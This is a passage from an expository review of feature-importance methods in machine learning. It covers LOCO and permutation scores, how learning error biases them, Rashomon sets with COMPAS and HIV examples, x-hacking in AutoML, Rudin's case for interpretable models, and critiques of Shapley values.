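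To estimate $\psi_j$, the analyst divides the data into parts and trains a full model and a reduced model on all but one part. For each case in the part she left out, she subtracts the full model's loss from the reduced model's loss. She repeats this for each part and averages the differences. She uses their spread to calculate the standard error, and from that the interval.

The procedure needs an adjustment for features with no importance. For such a feature, the two best predictors are the same, so with perfect models the difference would be zero in every case and the usual normal approximation would fail. The framework avoids this problem by estimating the two risks on separate halves of the data. Ewald and colleagues note that this may waste some of the information available for training.

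The framework allows any learning algorithm, provided that it learns fast enough. If $\|f_n - f^*\|$ is the root-mean-square distance between the predictions of the fitted model and those of the best possible predictor, the requirement is

$$\|f_n - f^*\| = o_P(n^{-1/4})$$

The distance must shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$ as the number of cases $n$ grows, and so must the distance between the reduced model and $f^*_{-j}$.

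The exponent comes from an identity that holds exactly under squared loss, where the excess risk equals the squared distance:

$$R(f_n) - R(f^*) = \|f_n - f^*\|^2$$

If the distance shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the excess risk shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, the rate at which the sampling error of an average shrinks. With enough data, the learning error is then negligible compared with the sampling error, so an interval that allows only for sampling error is valid. For 10,000 cases, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and its square is 0.01, the same as $n^{-1/2}$.

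A simple model of the right form meets the requirement easily, since its distance from the truth typically shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. A flexible model must also learn the form from the data, partly by predicting each new case from similar old ones. With many features, few cases are similar. Splitting each of the 12 bicycle features into just two ranges gives 4,096 combinations, and the 731 days in the data can cover fewer than a fifth of them.

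Paillard and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the error of a large neural network typically shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $d$ is the number of features. They expect random forests to behave similarly. With 12 features, the rate is $n^{-1/14}$. Halving the error at that rate takes $2^{14}$, or about 16,000, times as much data, compared with 16 times at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$.

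Such rates usually describe hard cases, and real data can be easier to learn from. Paillard and colleagues concede that learning may be faster if the outcome depends on only a few underlying dimensions, but they doubt it would be fast enough.

An analyst can check whether an interval contains the true importance only in a simulation, where she knows $f^*$. Zhao and Williamson generated 200 datasets, each with 1,000 cases and 60 features, of which only two affected a yes-or-no outcome. Each of these two had a true importance of 0.071. With a logistic regression, which had the right form, the framework's 95 percent intervals contained this value 88 percent of the time. With a random forest, they contained it only 57.5 percent of the time, and the average estimate was 0.059. The forest's standard errors were also smaller than the logistic regression's, so its intervals looked more precise even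 though they were wrong more often. With a linear model of the wrong form, the intervals contained the true value 90 percent of the time, but the standard errors were more than three times as large as the forest's.

Zhao and Williamson also analysed 611 HIV viruses, using about 800 features of each virus's surface protein to predict whether an antibody neutralises it. They sorted the features into 14 biological groups and compared the framework with a second method, which measures importance for a collection of fitted models. Both methods placed the exposed parts of the protein among the top groups, along with the site where the antibody binds and the site where the virus attaches to human cells. The importance of these two sites agrees with known biology, which is encouraging. The methods differed more on individual features inside the antibody's binding site. Both used the same kind of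 regularised logistic regression, so an error that this regression tends to make could appear in both sets of scores.

### How learning errors enter a LOCO score

Paillard and colleagues study LOCO without the requirement on the speed of learning. Their theorem, which they derived to compare ways of combining models, makes the milder assumptions that the fitted model's losses approach those of $f^*$, however slowly, and that the losses of $f^*$ have finite variance. It also requires test cases that are separate from the training cases and about as numerous.

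Let $\hat R(f)$ be the average loss of a function on the test cases and let $\mathcal{E}$ be the excess risk of the full model $f$. The gap between the test error the analyst observes and the risk she wants has three parts:

$$\hat R(f) - R(f^*) = \bigl[\hat R(f^*) - R(f^*)\bigr] + \mathcal{E} + r$$

The bracketed term is the chance difference between $f^*$'s average loss on the test set and its true risk, which is of order $n^{-1/2}$ by the central limit theorem. The excess risk $\mathcal{E}$ comes from imperfect learning. The remainder $r$ arises because the test set may happen to favor the fitted model over $f^*$. It has mean zero, and its variance is at most the mean squared difference between the two models' losses, divided by $n$. Since that mean squared difference goes to zero by assumption, $r$ shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$.

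The same argument applies to the reduced model, whose excess risk over $f^*_{-j}$ is $\mathcal{E}^{-j}$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the error in the estimated importance $\hat\psi_j$:

$$\hat\psi_j - \psi_j = \mathcal{E}^{-j} - \mathcal{E} + O_P(n^{-1/2})$$

The last term stands for random error that shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$.

Excess risks can give a useful feature a negative importance score. Suppose the best possible predictor has a risk of 1.00 with all the features and 1.05 without feature $j$, so the feature's true importance is 0.05. If the fitted full model has a risk of 1.10 and the fitted reduced model has a risk of 1.08, the estimated importance is $-0.02$.

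| | Full model | Reduced model | Reduced minus full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible risk | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Risk of the fitted model | 1.10 | 1.08 | −0.02 |
| Excess risk | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.07 |

The estimate is −0.02, so a useful feature looks harmful. This happens because the reduced model had less to learn and learned it better, which more than made up for the information it lacked. A larger test set would not help, because it shrinks only the random term and would just estimate −0.02 more precisely.

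Poor models can also give the right estimate if their errors cancel. If both excess risks had been 0.10, the estimate would have been 0.05. But the two models have different tasks, so there is no general reason to expect equal excess risks. In Zhao and Williamson's simulation, the forest's average estimate was too low by 0.012, which suggests that the full forest's excess risk was larger by about that amount. The estimate can also be too high. If a feature is useless and the reduced model happens to learn less well than the full one, the feature will seem to matter.

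A negative estimate is a warning, since the estimand cannot be negative. In another simulation, Zhao and Williamson obtained small negative averages for groups of pure noise features with the second method. They caution that such values do not indicate negative scientific importance, and in the HIV analysis they set that method's negative estimates to zero for presentation. Doing so is reasonable for noise features, but in the example above it would make a useful feature look irrelevant and remove the only visible sign of a problem.

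The theorem is consistent with the work of Williamson and his colleagues. If both excess risks shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, they become negligible relative to the random term and the interval is valid. The dispute is over whether this happens with the models people use, and the forest's coverage of 57.5 percent suggests that it often does not at ordinary sample sizes.

Paillard and colleagues prove a similar result for SAGE, whose error is a weighted average of differences in excess risk over all sets of features. If SAGE uses marginal averaging, the proof also requires that every combination of feature values can occur, which would not be true of two thermometers that always agree.

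### Why permutation scores behave differently

LOCO compares two models that can go wrong independently, whereas permutation importance uses the same model twice. Let $\delta = f - f^*$ be the model's error at a given input, and let $X'$ be the input after feature $j$ has received a new value. Under squared loss, and leaving aside the luck of the test set, a little algebra gives

$$\text{PI}_j(f) - \text{PI}_j(f^*) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f^*(X') - f^*(X))\,\delta(X')\bigr] + \mathbb{E}[\delta(X')^2] - \mathbb{E}[\delta(X)^2]$$

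The last expectation is the excess risk, and the one before it is the same quantity at the altered inputs. They cancel if $X'$ has the same distribution as $X$, which holds for conditional feature importance when the redrawing is correct, and for plain permutation importance when feature $j$ is independent of the others. What remains is proportional to the model's error. Paillard and colleagues contrast this linear dependence with the quadratic one in LOCO.

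For a feature that matters, the linear term can vanish more slowly than the excess risk, although according to their appendix it typically vanishes faster. Suppose that the outcome is $x$ plus noise, where $x$ has variance 1, and that the fitted model is $0.9x$. The excess risk is only $0.1^2 = 0.01$. LOCO with a perfect reduced model gives 0.99 instead of 1, but permutation importance falls from 2.0 to 1.8, an error of 10 percent. The permutation error is proportional to the coefficient's error of 0.1, while the LOCO error is proportional to its square, so a small learning error distorts the permutation score more.

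Permutation scores have an advantage over LOCO scores for features that do not matter. If $f^*$ ignores feature $j$, the linear term of the error is zero. If the feature is also independent of the others, the entire error is zero, and the feature scores zero on average however badly the model has learned. A LOCO score can be nonzero on average even when the feature is pure noise, because the two models it compares can differ in excess risk.

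Plain permutation loses this protection when features depend on each other. The model then predicts on unrealistic inputs, where training did little to correct its errors, and $\mathbb{E}[\delta(X')^2]$ can be far larger than the excess risk. The term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$ distorted the scores in this way. According to *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), the convergence of permutation importance is generally unclear. Conditional redrawing avoids unrealistic inputs but adds its own error if the analyst gets the conditional distribution wrong. In the experiments of Paillard and colleagues, this error did not seem to be the main limitation.

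### What the view concedes

Supporters of this view admit that its conditions are hard to meet. Ewald and colleagues write that constructing a loss-optimal model with certainty is virtually impossible in practice. One response is to make the model as accurate as possible, for example by combining many learning algorithms, as Williamson and colleagues do. Ewald and colleagues find this understandable but worry about explaining models of the highest complexity, which contain nearly unconstrained interactions. They point out that a direct statistical test of independence, which needs no predictive model, may be enough to tell whether a feature is associated with the outcome at all.

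Even a perfect estimate of these quantities would show what helps predict an outcome, not what causes it. Ewald and colleagues return to the doctor, who may want to treat the disease as well as predict it. Symptoms can help predict the disease because they are associated with it, but treating the symptoms does not affect the disease.

The estimands also depend on which features the data include. A duplicate thermometer reduces the LOCO importance of temperature to zero. Now suppose that rain discourages cycling only by making the roads wet. If the data include the state of the roads, rain adds no further information about rentals and its LOCO importance is zero, but preventing the rain would still raise rentals. Estimating such effects requires either an experiment or causal methods combined with assumptions about which variables influence which.

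## The view that importance belongs to the whole set of good models

When two thermometers always give identical readings, permutation importance has no single value for either one, because equally good models can use either thermometer or both. Many statisticians respond by choosing a different score. Others keep the score but measure it across all the models that predict well, instead of in just one.

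This view starts from Breiman's (2001) observation, in *Statistical Modeling*, that many different equations often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film by Akira Kurosawa in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. For example, an analyst who wants a formula with five of 30 available features has 142,506 sets to choose from, and it would be surprising if one of them were clearly the best. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) restates Breiman's argument that people who model how the data arose cannot tell which of the many good models generated the data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that researchers who each study one model can draw different conclusions from identical data.

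### The range of importance across good models

Fisher and colleagues turned the observation into a method. They start with a model family $F$, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ that predicts well, and a tolerance $\epsilon$. The Rashomon set contains every model in the family whose risk is at most $\epsilon$ above that of the reference:

$$\mathcal{G}_\epsilon = \{f \in F : R(f) \le R(f_{\text{ref}}) + \epsilon\}$$

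In practice, an analyst uses average losses on a sample instead of risks, and often takes the best model she has found as the reference. If $I_j(f)$ is the importance of feature $j$ to model $f$, the model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest importance in the set:

$$\Bigl[\,\min_{f \in \mathcal{G}_\epsilon} I_j(f),\ \max_{f \in \mathcal{G}_\epsilon} I_j(f)\Bigr]$$

If the upper end of the range is low, no good model in the family depends much on the feature, and the analyst can drop it with little loss in performance. If the lower end is high, every good model depends on it. The range does not depend on which training algorithm the analyst used.

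Consider again the outcome $3a + b$ plus noise of variance 4, and let the family be all formulas $w_1 a + w_2 b$. With a tolerance of 0.4, which is a tenth of the lowest possible risk, the Rashomon set contains the formulas that satisfy

$$(w_1 - 3)^2 + (w_2 - 1)^2 \le 0.4$$

The faulty model $2.5a + 1.2b$ is one of the good models, since its excess risk is 0.29. Permutation importance is $6w_1$ for $a$ and $2w_2$ for $b$, so across the good models it ranges from 14.2 to 21.8 for $a$ and from 0.7 to 3.3 for $b$. The analyst cannot determine either value exactly, but $a$ is more important than $b$ in every good model.

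The ranking is much less secure if the features are correlated. With a correlation of 0.95 and everything else unchanged, the formula $a + 2.9b$ has an excess risk of only 0.39, so it belongs to the set of good models. Its permutation importances are 2.4 for $a$ and 16.8 for $b$, while those of the true formula are 18 and 2.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no choice of score avoids this kind of conflict. A ranking is faithful if it reflects the model, stable if it survives retraining, and complete if it orders every pair of features. Suppose one good model relies more on $a$ and another more on $b$. A faithful and complete ranking must rank $a$ above $b$ for the first model and $b$ above $a$ for the second, so it is not stable. Caraker and colleagues also tested gradient-boosted trees, which add small trees one at a time to correct earlier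 errors. Retraining with different random seeds produced unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. Someone who studies the whole Rashomon set gives up completeness and reports that the order of some features is unsettled.

### Race, sex and a secret risk score

Fisher and colleagues applied model class reliance to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Its maker keeps the formula secret, and critics worry that the scores depend on race through other variables. They had the scores of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Because they wanted to learn about COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues studied models that predict its score for violent reoffending, not whether the defendant reoffended.

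They used a flexible family of smooth functions and set the tolerance to a tenth of the cross-validated loss. They used data from 500 defendants to set up the family and train the reference model, and data from the other 2,873 to estimate importance. The scores below are permutation importances in ratio form, so a score of 1 means no reliance.

| | Race and sex | Age, number of prior offences, felony charge |
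|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Range across good models | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| Range with 95 percent sampling allowance | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Shuffling race and sex raises the loss of any good model in the family by at most 56 percent. One could not have established this limit from the reference model's score of 1.09. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play somewhere between no role and a modest role in COMPAS scores.

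This conclusion about COMPAS assumes that some good model in the family relies on race, sex and their unrecorded proxies exactly as much as COMPAS does, and outsiders cannot check this. The conclusion also depends on how the variables are divided. Prior offences count here as acceptable factors, although Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that prior convictions can act as a proxy for race where arrest rates are unequal. A low score for race and sex therefore does not show that COMPAS treats racial groups alike.

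Inferring a feature's true importance from the Rashomon set relies on a similar assumption. Fisher and colleagues hope that the family contains a good model that gives the feature the right importance, even if no model in the family captures the true relationship. They tested this in a simulation by fitting straight-line models to outcomes with increasing curvature. The intervals for model class reliance contained the true importance at least 95 percent of the time up to moderate curvature, where standard bootstrap intervals were already beginning to fail. Both methods failed with stronger curvature, and more data generally made them worse because the intervals narrowed around a biased answer. The model class reliance intervals were more robust, but they were typically two to four times as wide as the bootstrap intervals.

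### Resampling the data as well

A Rashomon set computed from one sample depends on which cases that sample happened to include. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, show how serious this can be with an artificial dataset of 124 cases. They drew 500 bootstrap samples, each of 124 cases picked at random with replacement, and computed the Rashomon set of each. The smallest set had ten models and the largest over ten thousand. In one bootstrap sample, the importance of a certain feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good models did not rely on it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good model seemed to rely on it.

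Their remedy, the Rashomon importance distribution, combines the sets from many resamples:

1. Draw $B$ bootstrap samples from the data.
2. For each sample $b$, find the whole Rashomon set $\mathcal{G}_b$.
3. Compute the importance of feature $j$ to every model in $\mathcal{G}_b$, and record the share of models for which it is at most $k$.
4. Average these shares over the samples, for every value of $k$:

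$$\widehat{\text{RID}}_j(k) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{\#\{f \in \mathcal{G}_b : I_j(f) \le k\}}{\#\,\mathcal{G}_b}$$

The result is a distribution, and the analyst can use it to find an average, a spread, or the share of good models that use the feature. Every bootstrap sample has the same weight, however many models it produces. If 9 of 10 models use a feature in one sample and 3,000 of 10,000 use it in another, the share is the average of 90 and 30 percent, which is 60 percent. Pooling all the models would give 30 percent.

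Donnelly and colleagues tested the Rashomon importance distribution on four simulated processes. It separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones every time, but so did four of the simpler methods they tried. In a harder test, they checked whether an interval computed from one dataset would contain a feature's importance to the true function, measured on 500 new datasets. Its intervals contained that value 95 percent of the time, while the intervals from each competing method almost never did for at least one feature.

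They then looked for genes that predict how actively HIV replicates its genetic material in infected human cells. They used data from 14,614 cells, half with high activity, and took sparse decision trees, which have few branches, as the model family. The top gene was LINC00486, which no earlier work had connected with HIV. On average over 738 bootstrap samples, it had positive importance in 78.4 percent of the good trees. Three other highly ranked genes had known links to HIV.

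Donnelly and colleagues describe this as evidence that good models need LINC00486. That seems too strong, because they also report that the gene's range of importance included zero in 96.2 percent of the bootstrap samples. Most good trees used the gene, but in nearly every sample some good tree could do without it. The cells also came from only two donors, so resampling them cannot show how much the result would vary between people. The ranking is easier to defend as a way to choose genes for expensive experiments, which is the use Donnelly and colleagues propose.

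They prove that the distribution converges to the feature's importance in the true process, but they assume that models with losses similar to those of the true process also give the feature similar importance. This assumption fails for permutation importance in the twin thermometer example, where models with exactly the same loss give one thermometer scores of 0 and 2. Without the assumption, they guarantee only that, with 738 bootstrap samples, each point of the estimated distribution is, with 95 percent confidence, within 0.05 of the value that endless resampling of the same data would give.

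### Choosing a model for its explanation

The Rashomon effect also makes abuse possible. A researcher can train many models, keep those with nearly the best accuracy, and publish the one whose importance scores suit her theory. A reader who checks the reported accuracy will find nothing wrong. Sharma and colleagues called this x-hacking in 2024 and showed that it is feasible with automated machine learning (AutoML). AutoML software trains many kinds of model and returns the best.

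Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, measured how much room two AutoML packages leave for it. For each feature, they calculate the share of near-optimal models that place it among their top $k$ features. They then take the feature with the largest share and subtract that share from 1:

$$\text{XHack} = 1 - \max_j \frac{\#\{f \in \mathcal{G}_\epsilon : j \text{ is in the top } k \text{ for } f\}}{\#\,\mathcal{G}_\epsilon}$$

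A value of 0.6 means that even the most widely supported feature is in the top $k$ for only 40 percent of the good models.

Woźnica and colleagues ran both packages on 28 datasets with two possible outcomes. For AutoGluon, the measure was close to zero on most datasets at small tolerances, so its good models had at least one leading feature in common. For H2O, the measure was clearly higher and varied more. They attribute the gap to how the packages build models, and warn that H2O users face a considerably higher risk.

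Their comparison of AutoGluon and H2O is not entirely even. Memory problems forced them to cap H2O at 20 models. They also calculated permutation importance for all the AutoGluon models but used a weight-based score for H2O's neural networks, so some of the conflict within H2O may come from the difference in scores rather than from the models. A value of zero also doesn't rule out x-hacking, although Woźnica and colleagues say it does. If every model puts age in its top five, the measure is zero even when an analyst could change the other four features by choosing a different model.

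An analyst can also select an explanation without meaning to. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) fitted 10,000 logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue using the activity of 1,000 genes. The models covered every combination of 100 strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and 100 splits of the patients into training and test groups. Models fitted on the same split differed only in the strength of the penalty.

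The average accuracy was 98.4 percent, and the strongly and weakly regularised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points, but different genes ranked highly in each group. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly regularised models and in none for weakly regularised models. CCK was among the top 50 in 2 splits for strongly regularised models and in 87 for weakly regularised models.

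Researchers usually try a grid of penalties, and many then average the scores over the grid. When Bensmail simulated this practice, the reported list of 50 genes shared 41 with its closest single model. Which model was closest depended on where the researcher centred the grid (rank correlation 0.92). HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 simulated reports from a conventional grid, although laboratory studies of colorectal tumours independently support its link with cancer. A researcher could therefore miss the gene because of a technical setting that she never considered a scientific choice.

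Even with every setting fixed, training a neural network involves chance. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three sources of it: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On each of three tabular and two image datasets, they trained 100 networks per source, varying only that source.

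On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally produced the least agreement about the most important features. It also tended to produce the smallest Rashomon sets, because accuracy varied more and fewer networks came close to the best accuracy. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much their explanations conflict. On images, the three sources of variation differed less.

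### Variables that nobody recorded

A Rashomon set normally contains only models of the recorded features. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) extends it to unobserved confounding, where a missing variable distorts the apparent role of the recorded ones. In the paper's credit data example, the percentage of a borrower's accounts that carry a balance appears to predict default when used alone, but the range of its importance includes zero once other known predictors are added.

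Their method, UNIVERSE, uses the Rashomon set to account for variables that the analyst cannot add. Suppose the bicycle records lack a column for school holidays. The true relationship then has two versions, one for holidays and one for term time, and each uses only the recorded features. A single compromise model would predict all days better than either version. But if the analyst can give an upper limit on the loss of both versions, and the model family can represent them, then both belong to the set of models within that limit. The lowest and highest importance of a feature in this set then bound its importance in both versions.

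They need a further step for permutation importance because the weather differs between holidays and term time. They prove that the final bounds contain the true importance with a chosen probability. However, the analyst has to choose the ceiling based on her beliefs about data she has never seen. If she sets it low, she is in effect assuming that the records already include most of what matters.

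### How the tolerance changes the answer

Critics of Rashomon sets often object that the tolerance is arbitrary, and the studies above use very different ones. Fisher and colleagues allow a tenth of the loss, Bensmail one percentage point of accuracy, and Woźnica and colleagues anything from 1 to 25 percent of the best score. The choice can change the conclusion. When $a$ and $b$ had a correlation of 0.95 and the tolerance was 0.4, the set included a model that ranked $b$ first. With a tolerance of 0.04, $a$ has an importance of at least 11 and $b$ less than 6 in every model in the set.

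A tolerance can also look stricter than it is. Bensmail's models make errors on about 1.6 percent of patients, so a tolerance of one percentage point admits models that make over 50 percent more errors than the best one. The gap of 0.21 points is about an eighth of the error rate, and the strongly regularised models were more accurate in 96 of the 100 splits. Someone who insists on the most accurate model therefore has a slight reason to prefer those models' genes.

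One reply is to use the data to choose the tolerance. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) recommends fitting models on one part of the training data and choosing the tolerance by their accuracy on the rest. In its example, the average accuracy of the models in the set peaked at a tolerance of 0.016. This suits the paper's purpose, because the models serve as a committee that picks which cases to label next. But the tolerance that gives the most accurate committee does not necessarily give the right range of importance.

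Another reply is that the tolerance should depend on the purpose. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) advises companies searching for a less discriminatory model to set the highest tolerance at which they would still be comfortable using the worst-performing model it allows. A scientist has no such trade-off to make, but she can avoid committing to one number by plotting the range of importance scores against the tolerance, as Fisher and colleagues did for COMPAS.

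The most convincing reply is that part of the tolerance has a statistical meaning. With limited data, the best model in the population may look slightly worse than others in the sample, and the set should be large enough to include it anyway. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues calculate how much to add to the threshold. For a loss between 0 and 1, $n$ cases, at most $C$ models in the population's Rashomon set and a failure probability of $\delta$, the addition is

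$$\epsilon_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(C/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With a million models and a 5 percent chance of failure, the allowance is 0.11 for 731 cases and 0.009 for 100,000. This gives a principled reason for the set to narrow as more data are collected. With only 731 cases, however, the allowance is so large that the set may include models nobody would call good.

### Sets that nobody can list

Finding a feature's highest and lowest importance requires searching the whole Rashomon set, which is possible only for some model families. Fisher and colleagues gave procedures for linear models and certain smooth functions, and left neural networks as an open problem. Software that lists every good sparse decision tree appeared shortly before Donnelly and colleagues published their method in 2023. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) uses graphics processors to find and store near-optimal regressions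 with few features. In one of its examples, feature 599 took the place of feature 600 and had a similar importance score, which suggests that the two are close substitutes. A list of good models reveals this, while the single best model would omit one of the two features.

The range of importance computed from sparse trees covers only sparse trees, even if these may be flexible enough for many problems, as defenders point out. If a good neural network relies on a feature that no good sparse tree uses, the range for trees won't show this.

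For neural networks, researchers settle for a sample of the good models. Apicella and colleagues describe theirs as the good models that their training procedures can reach. They checked whether 100 networks were enough to estimate what share of a pool falls within the tolerance, and found that the typical standard deviation of the estimate fell from 0.097 with 10 networks to 0.032 with 100. Even with 100, the estimate still describes networks trained in one way, with one optimiser. A sample may also miss the most extreme good models, so it can understate the true range of importance but not overstate it. A narrow range of importance across sampled networks is therefore weaker evidence than a narrow range across a complete set of trees.

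### Ranges too wide to use

Even a complete set of good models can give a range too wide to show how important a feature is. For the twin thermometers, the permutation importance of one thermometer runs from 0 to 2 if the family contains only weighted averages of the two readings, but has no upper limit if the family allows any weights. For example, ten times the first reading minus nine times the second predicts exactly as well on real days, and gives the first thermometer an importance of 200. The upper end of the range therefore depends on how tightly the analyst restricts the family. The same was true for COMPAS, where 3.61 was the highest value that any model in the family could reach, good or bad.

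Fisher and colleagues regard a wide range of importance values as the correct answer when features carry the same information. A wide range keeps an analyst from treating one model's ranking as a fact, but it gives a scientist little help in choosing her next experiment. The Rashomon importance distribution is more informative because it shows which values are common within the range. However, which values are common depends on how one counts models. If a family can express the same rule in ten slightly different trees, that rule is counted ten times. For continuous families, Donnelly and colleagues usually measure volume in parameter space, which changes if one writes the same models with different parameters.

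In 2023, Laberge and colleagues proposed a more cautious summary that keeps only the comparisons on which every good model agrees. If all the good models rank temperature above wind speed but disagree about humidity, the analyst reports that temperature ranks above wind speed and leaves humidity unranked.

Fisher and colleagues also suggest switching to a form of conditional feature importance, which generally gives narrower ranges but is harder to estimate. For the twin thermometers, the range shrinks to zero. This result is precise, but it measures only what one thermometer adds to the other.

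## The view that readable models should replace post-hoc explanation

An analyst who has a range of importance across many good models still has to interpret scores. Some of those models may be simple enough to read in full, and she could use one of them instead of a complicated model with scores attached. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the best-known case for doing this wherever a wrong decision can seriously harm someone, as in bail hearings, medicine and lending.

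A readable model is one whose whole calculation a person can follow, such as a short list of rules, a scorecard that adds up points, or an additive model. Rudin calls such models "interpretable" and thinks each field has to define the word for itself.

### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin argues that if an explanation agreed with the model everywhere, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matches 90 percent of a model's predictions is wrong about the other 10 percent, and a defendant assessed by the model cannot tell whether his case is one of them.

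An explanation can match a model's predictions perfectly and still use different features. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, the secret risk score for defendants, with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an approximation can use race to imitate a model that uses only those two features.

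The argument is strongest against explanations that try to reproduce the model, such as LIME's linear formula. A gradient or a permutation score only summarises one aspect of the model and can describe that aspect exactly, just as an average can be right without replacing the numbers behind it. Rudin partly accepts this, since she suggests renaming many explanations "summaries of predictions". She objects that saliency maps leave out too much. In her example, the maps of the evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky and that it shows a transverse flute look essentially the same.

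### Whether readable models predict as well

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant

1. is a man aged 18 to 20, or
2. is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
3. has more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of both false alarms and missed arrests. An algorithm called CORELS found the list by searching a family $F$ of rule lists for the one that minimises

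$$\frac{\text{number of training cases misclassified}}{n} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only when it lowers the training error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is a hard computational problem, but CORELS solved this one in under a minute.

The COMPAS comparison shows that a court does not need 130 factors, but it does not show that readable models can match the best machine learning models, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be readable if its maker published the formula. A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO is better evidence. The organisers asked for a black box that predicted loan defaults, along with an explanation of it. Readable models predicted just as well, and an additive model won one of the prizes. In Rudin's own work on New York's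 electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. She and her colleagues gained more by interpreting the models and correcting the data.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid a black box when an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder rule would make companies report how well readable models perform on the same task. She says she has not yet come across a high-stakes problem that required a black box, although her experience is mostly with tabular data.

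In her 2025 essay on Breiman, Rudin explains why simple models often do well. When outcomes are noisy, complicated models predict new cases poorly, so analysts switch to a simpler family of functions. A larger share of the models in that family are about equally good, and when there are many good models, some of them are probably close to an even simpler function. The argument holds only if outcomes are noisy enough and simple functions can approximate the complicated ones.

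As a rough illustration, leaving $b$ out of the formula $3a + b$ adds 1 to the risk. If the noise has variance 4 and the analyst tolerates a tenth more than the lowest possible risk, she can accept an increase of at most 0.4, so she has to keep $b$. If the noise has variance 10, she can accept an increase of 1, so the one-feature formula $3a$ counts as a good model.

Rudin draws support from an early reply to Breiman by Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO). Hoadley reported that models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on test data. His scorecard also slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights.

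### When Shapley values conflict with intuition

Replacing a model with a readable one is more attractive if the original model's importance scores cannot be trusted even when computed exactly. In 2020 Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argued that Shapley values are a poor measure of feature importance. They objected to conditional averaging because it can credit a feature the model does not use, and to marginal averaging because it uses unrealistic inputs. They also argued that a sum of separate contributions poorly describes a model in which features interact.

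A product of two features shows the difficulty with interactions. Let $f = x_1 x_2$, where the features are independent and have mean 0. The expected output is 0 unless both features are known, so each feature's score is always half the prediction. At $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 10$, the prediction is 1 and each score is ½. Yet adding 0.1 to $x_1$ doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to $x_2$ raises it by only 1 percent.

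Such examples show that the Shapley axioms do not determine what people mean by importance, but the examples do not show that Shapley values mismeasure the quantity they define.

### A decision tree with a misleading score

Huang and Marques-Silva make a stronger accusation. In an early statement of it, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they write that Shapley values will "necessarily" yield misleading information, but they prove only that this happens for some classifiers and inputs.

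*Explainability is Not a Game* gives the example of a college that uses a decision tree to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The tree predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students, it predicts 0 for those who don't study arts, 4 for arts students from non-urban homes, and 7 for arts students from urban homes. The task is to explain the prediction of 1 for an honours student from an urban home who studies science.

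Marques-Silva and Huang judge the scores by a logical standard. They look for sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction and from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. Here the only such set contains just honours status, so home and field of study are irrelevant.

To calculate the SHAP scores, they treat all 12 combinations of feature values as equally likely. The expected output then depends on what one knows about the student:

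| Known facts | Expected output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17/12 |
| Urban home | 5/3 |
| Science | 1/2 |
| Urban home and science | 1/2 |
| Honours, with or without the other facts | 1 |

Learning that she is an honours student lowers the expected output by 5/12 if it is the first fact, and by 2/3 if only her home is known. It raises the expected output by 1/2 if her field is known, whether or not her home is known too. With the Shapley weights, these changes cancel:

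$$\phi_{\text{honours}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(-\tfrac{5}{12}\right) + \tfrac{1}{6}\left(-\tfrac{2}{3}\right) + \tfrac{1}{6}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 0$$

Her home scores 1/12 and her field scores −1/2, although neither affects her prediction. Honours status, which alone decides the prediction, scores zero. If the predictions for arts students change from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3, honours status becomes the top feature with a score of 5/18, even though the tree treats honours students exactly as before.

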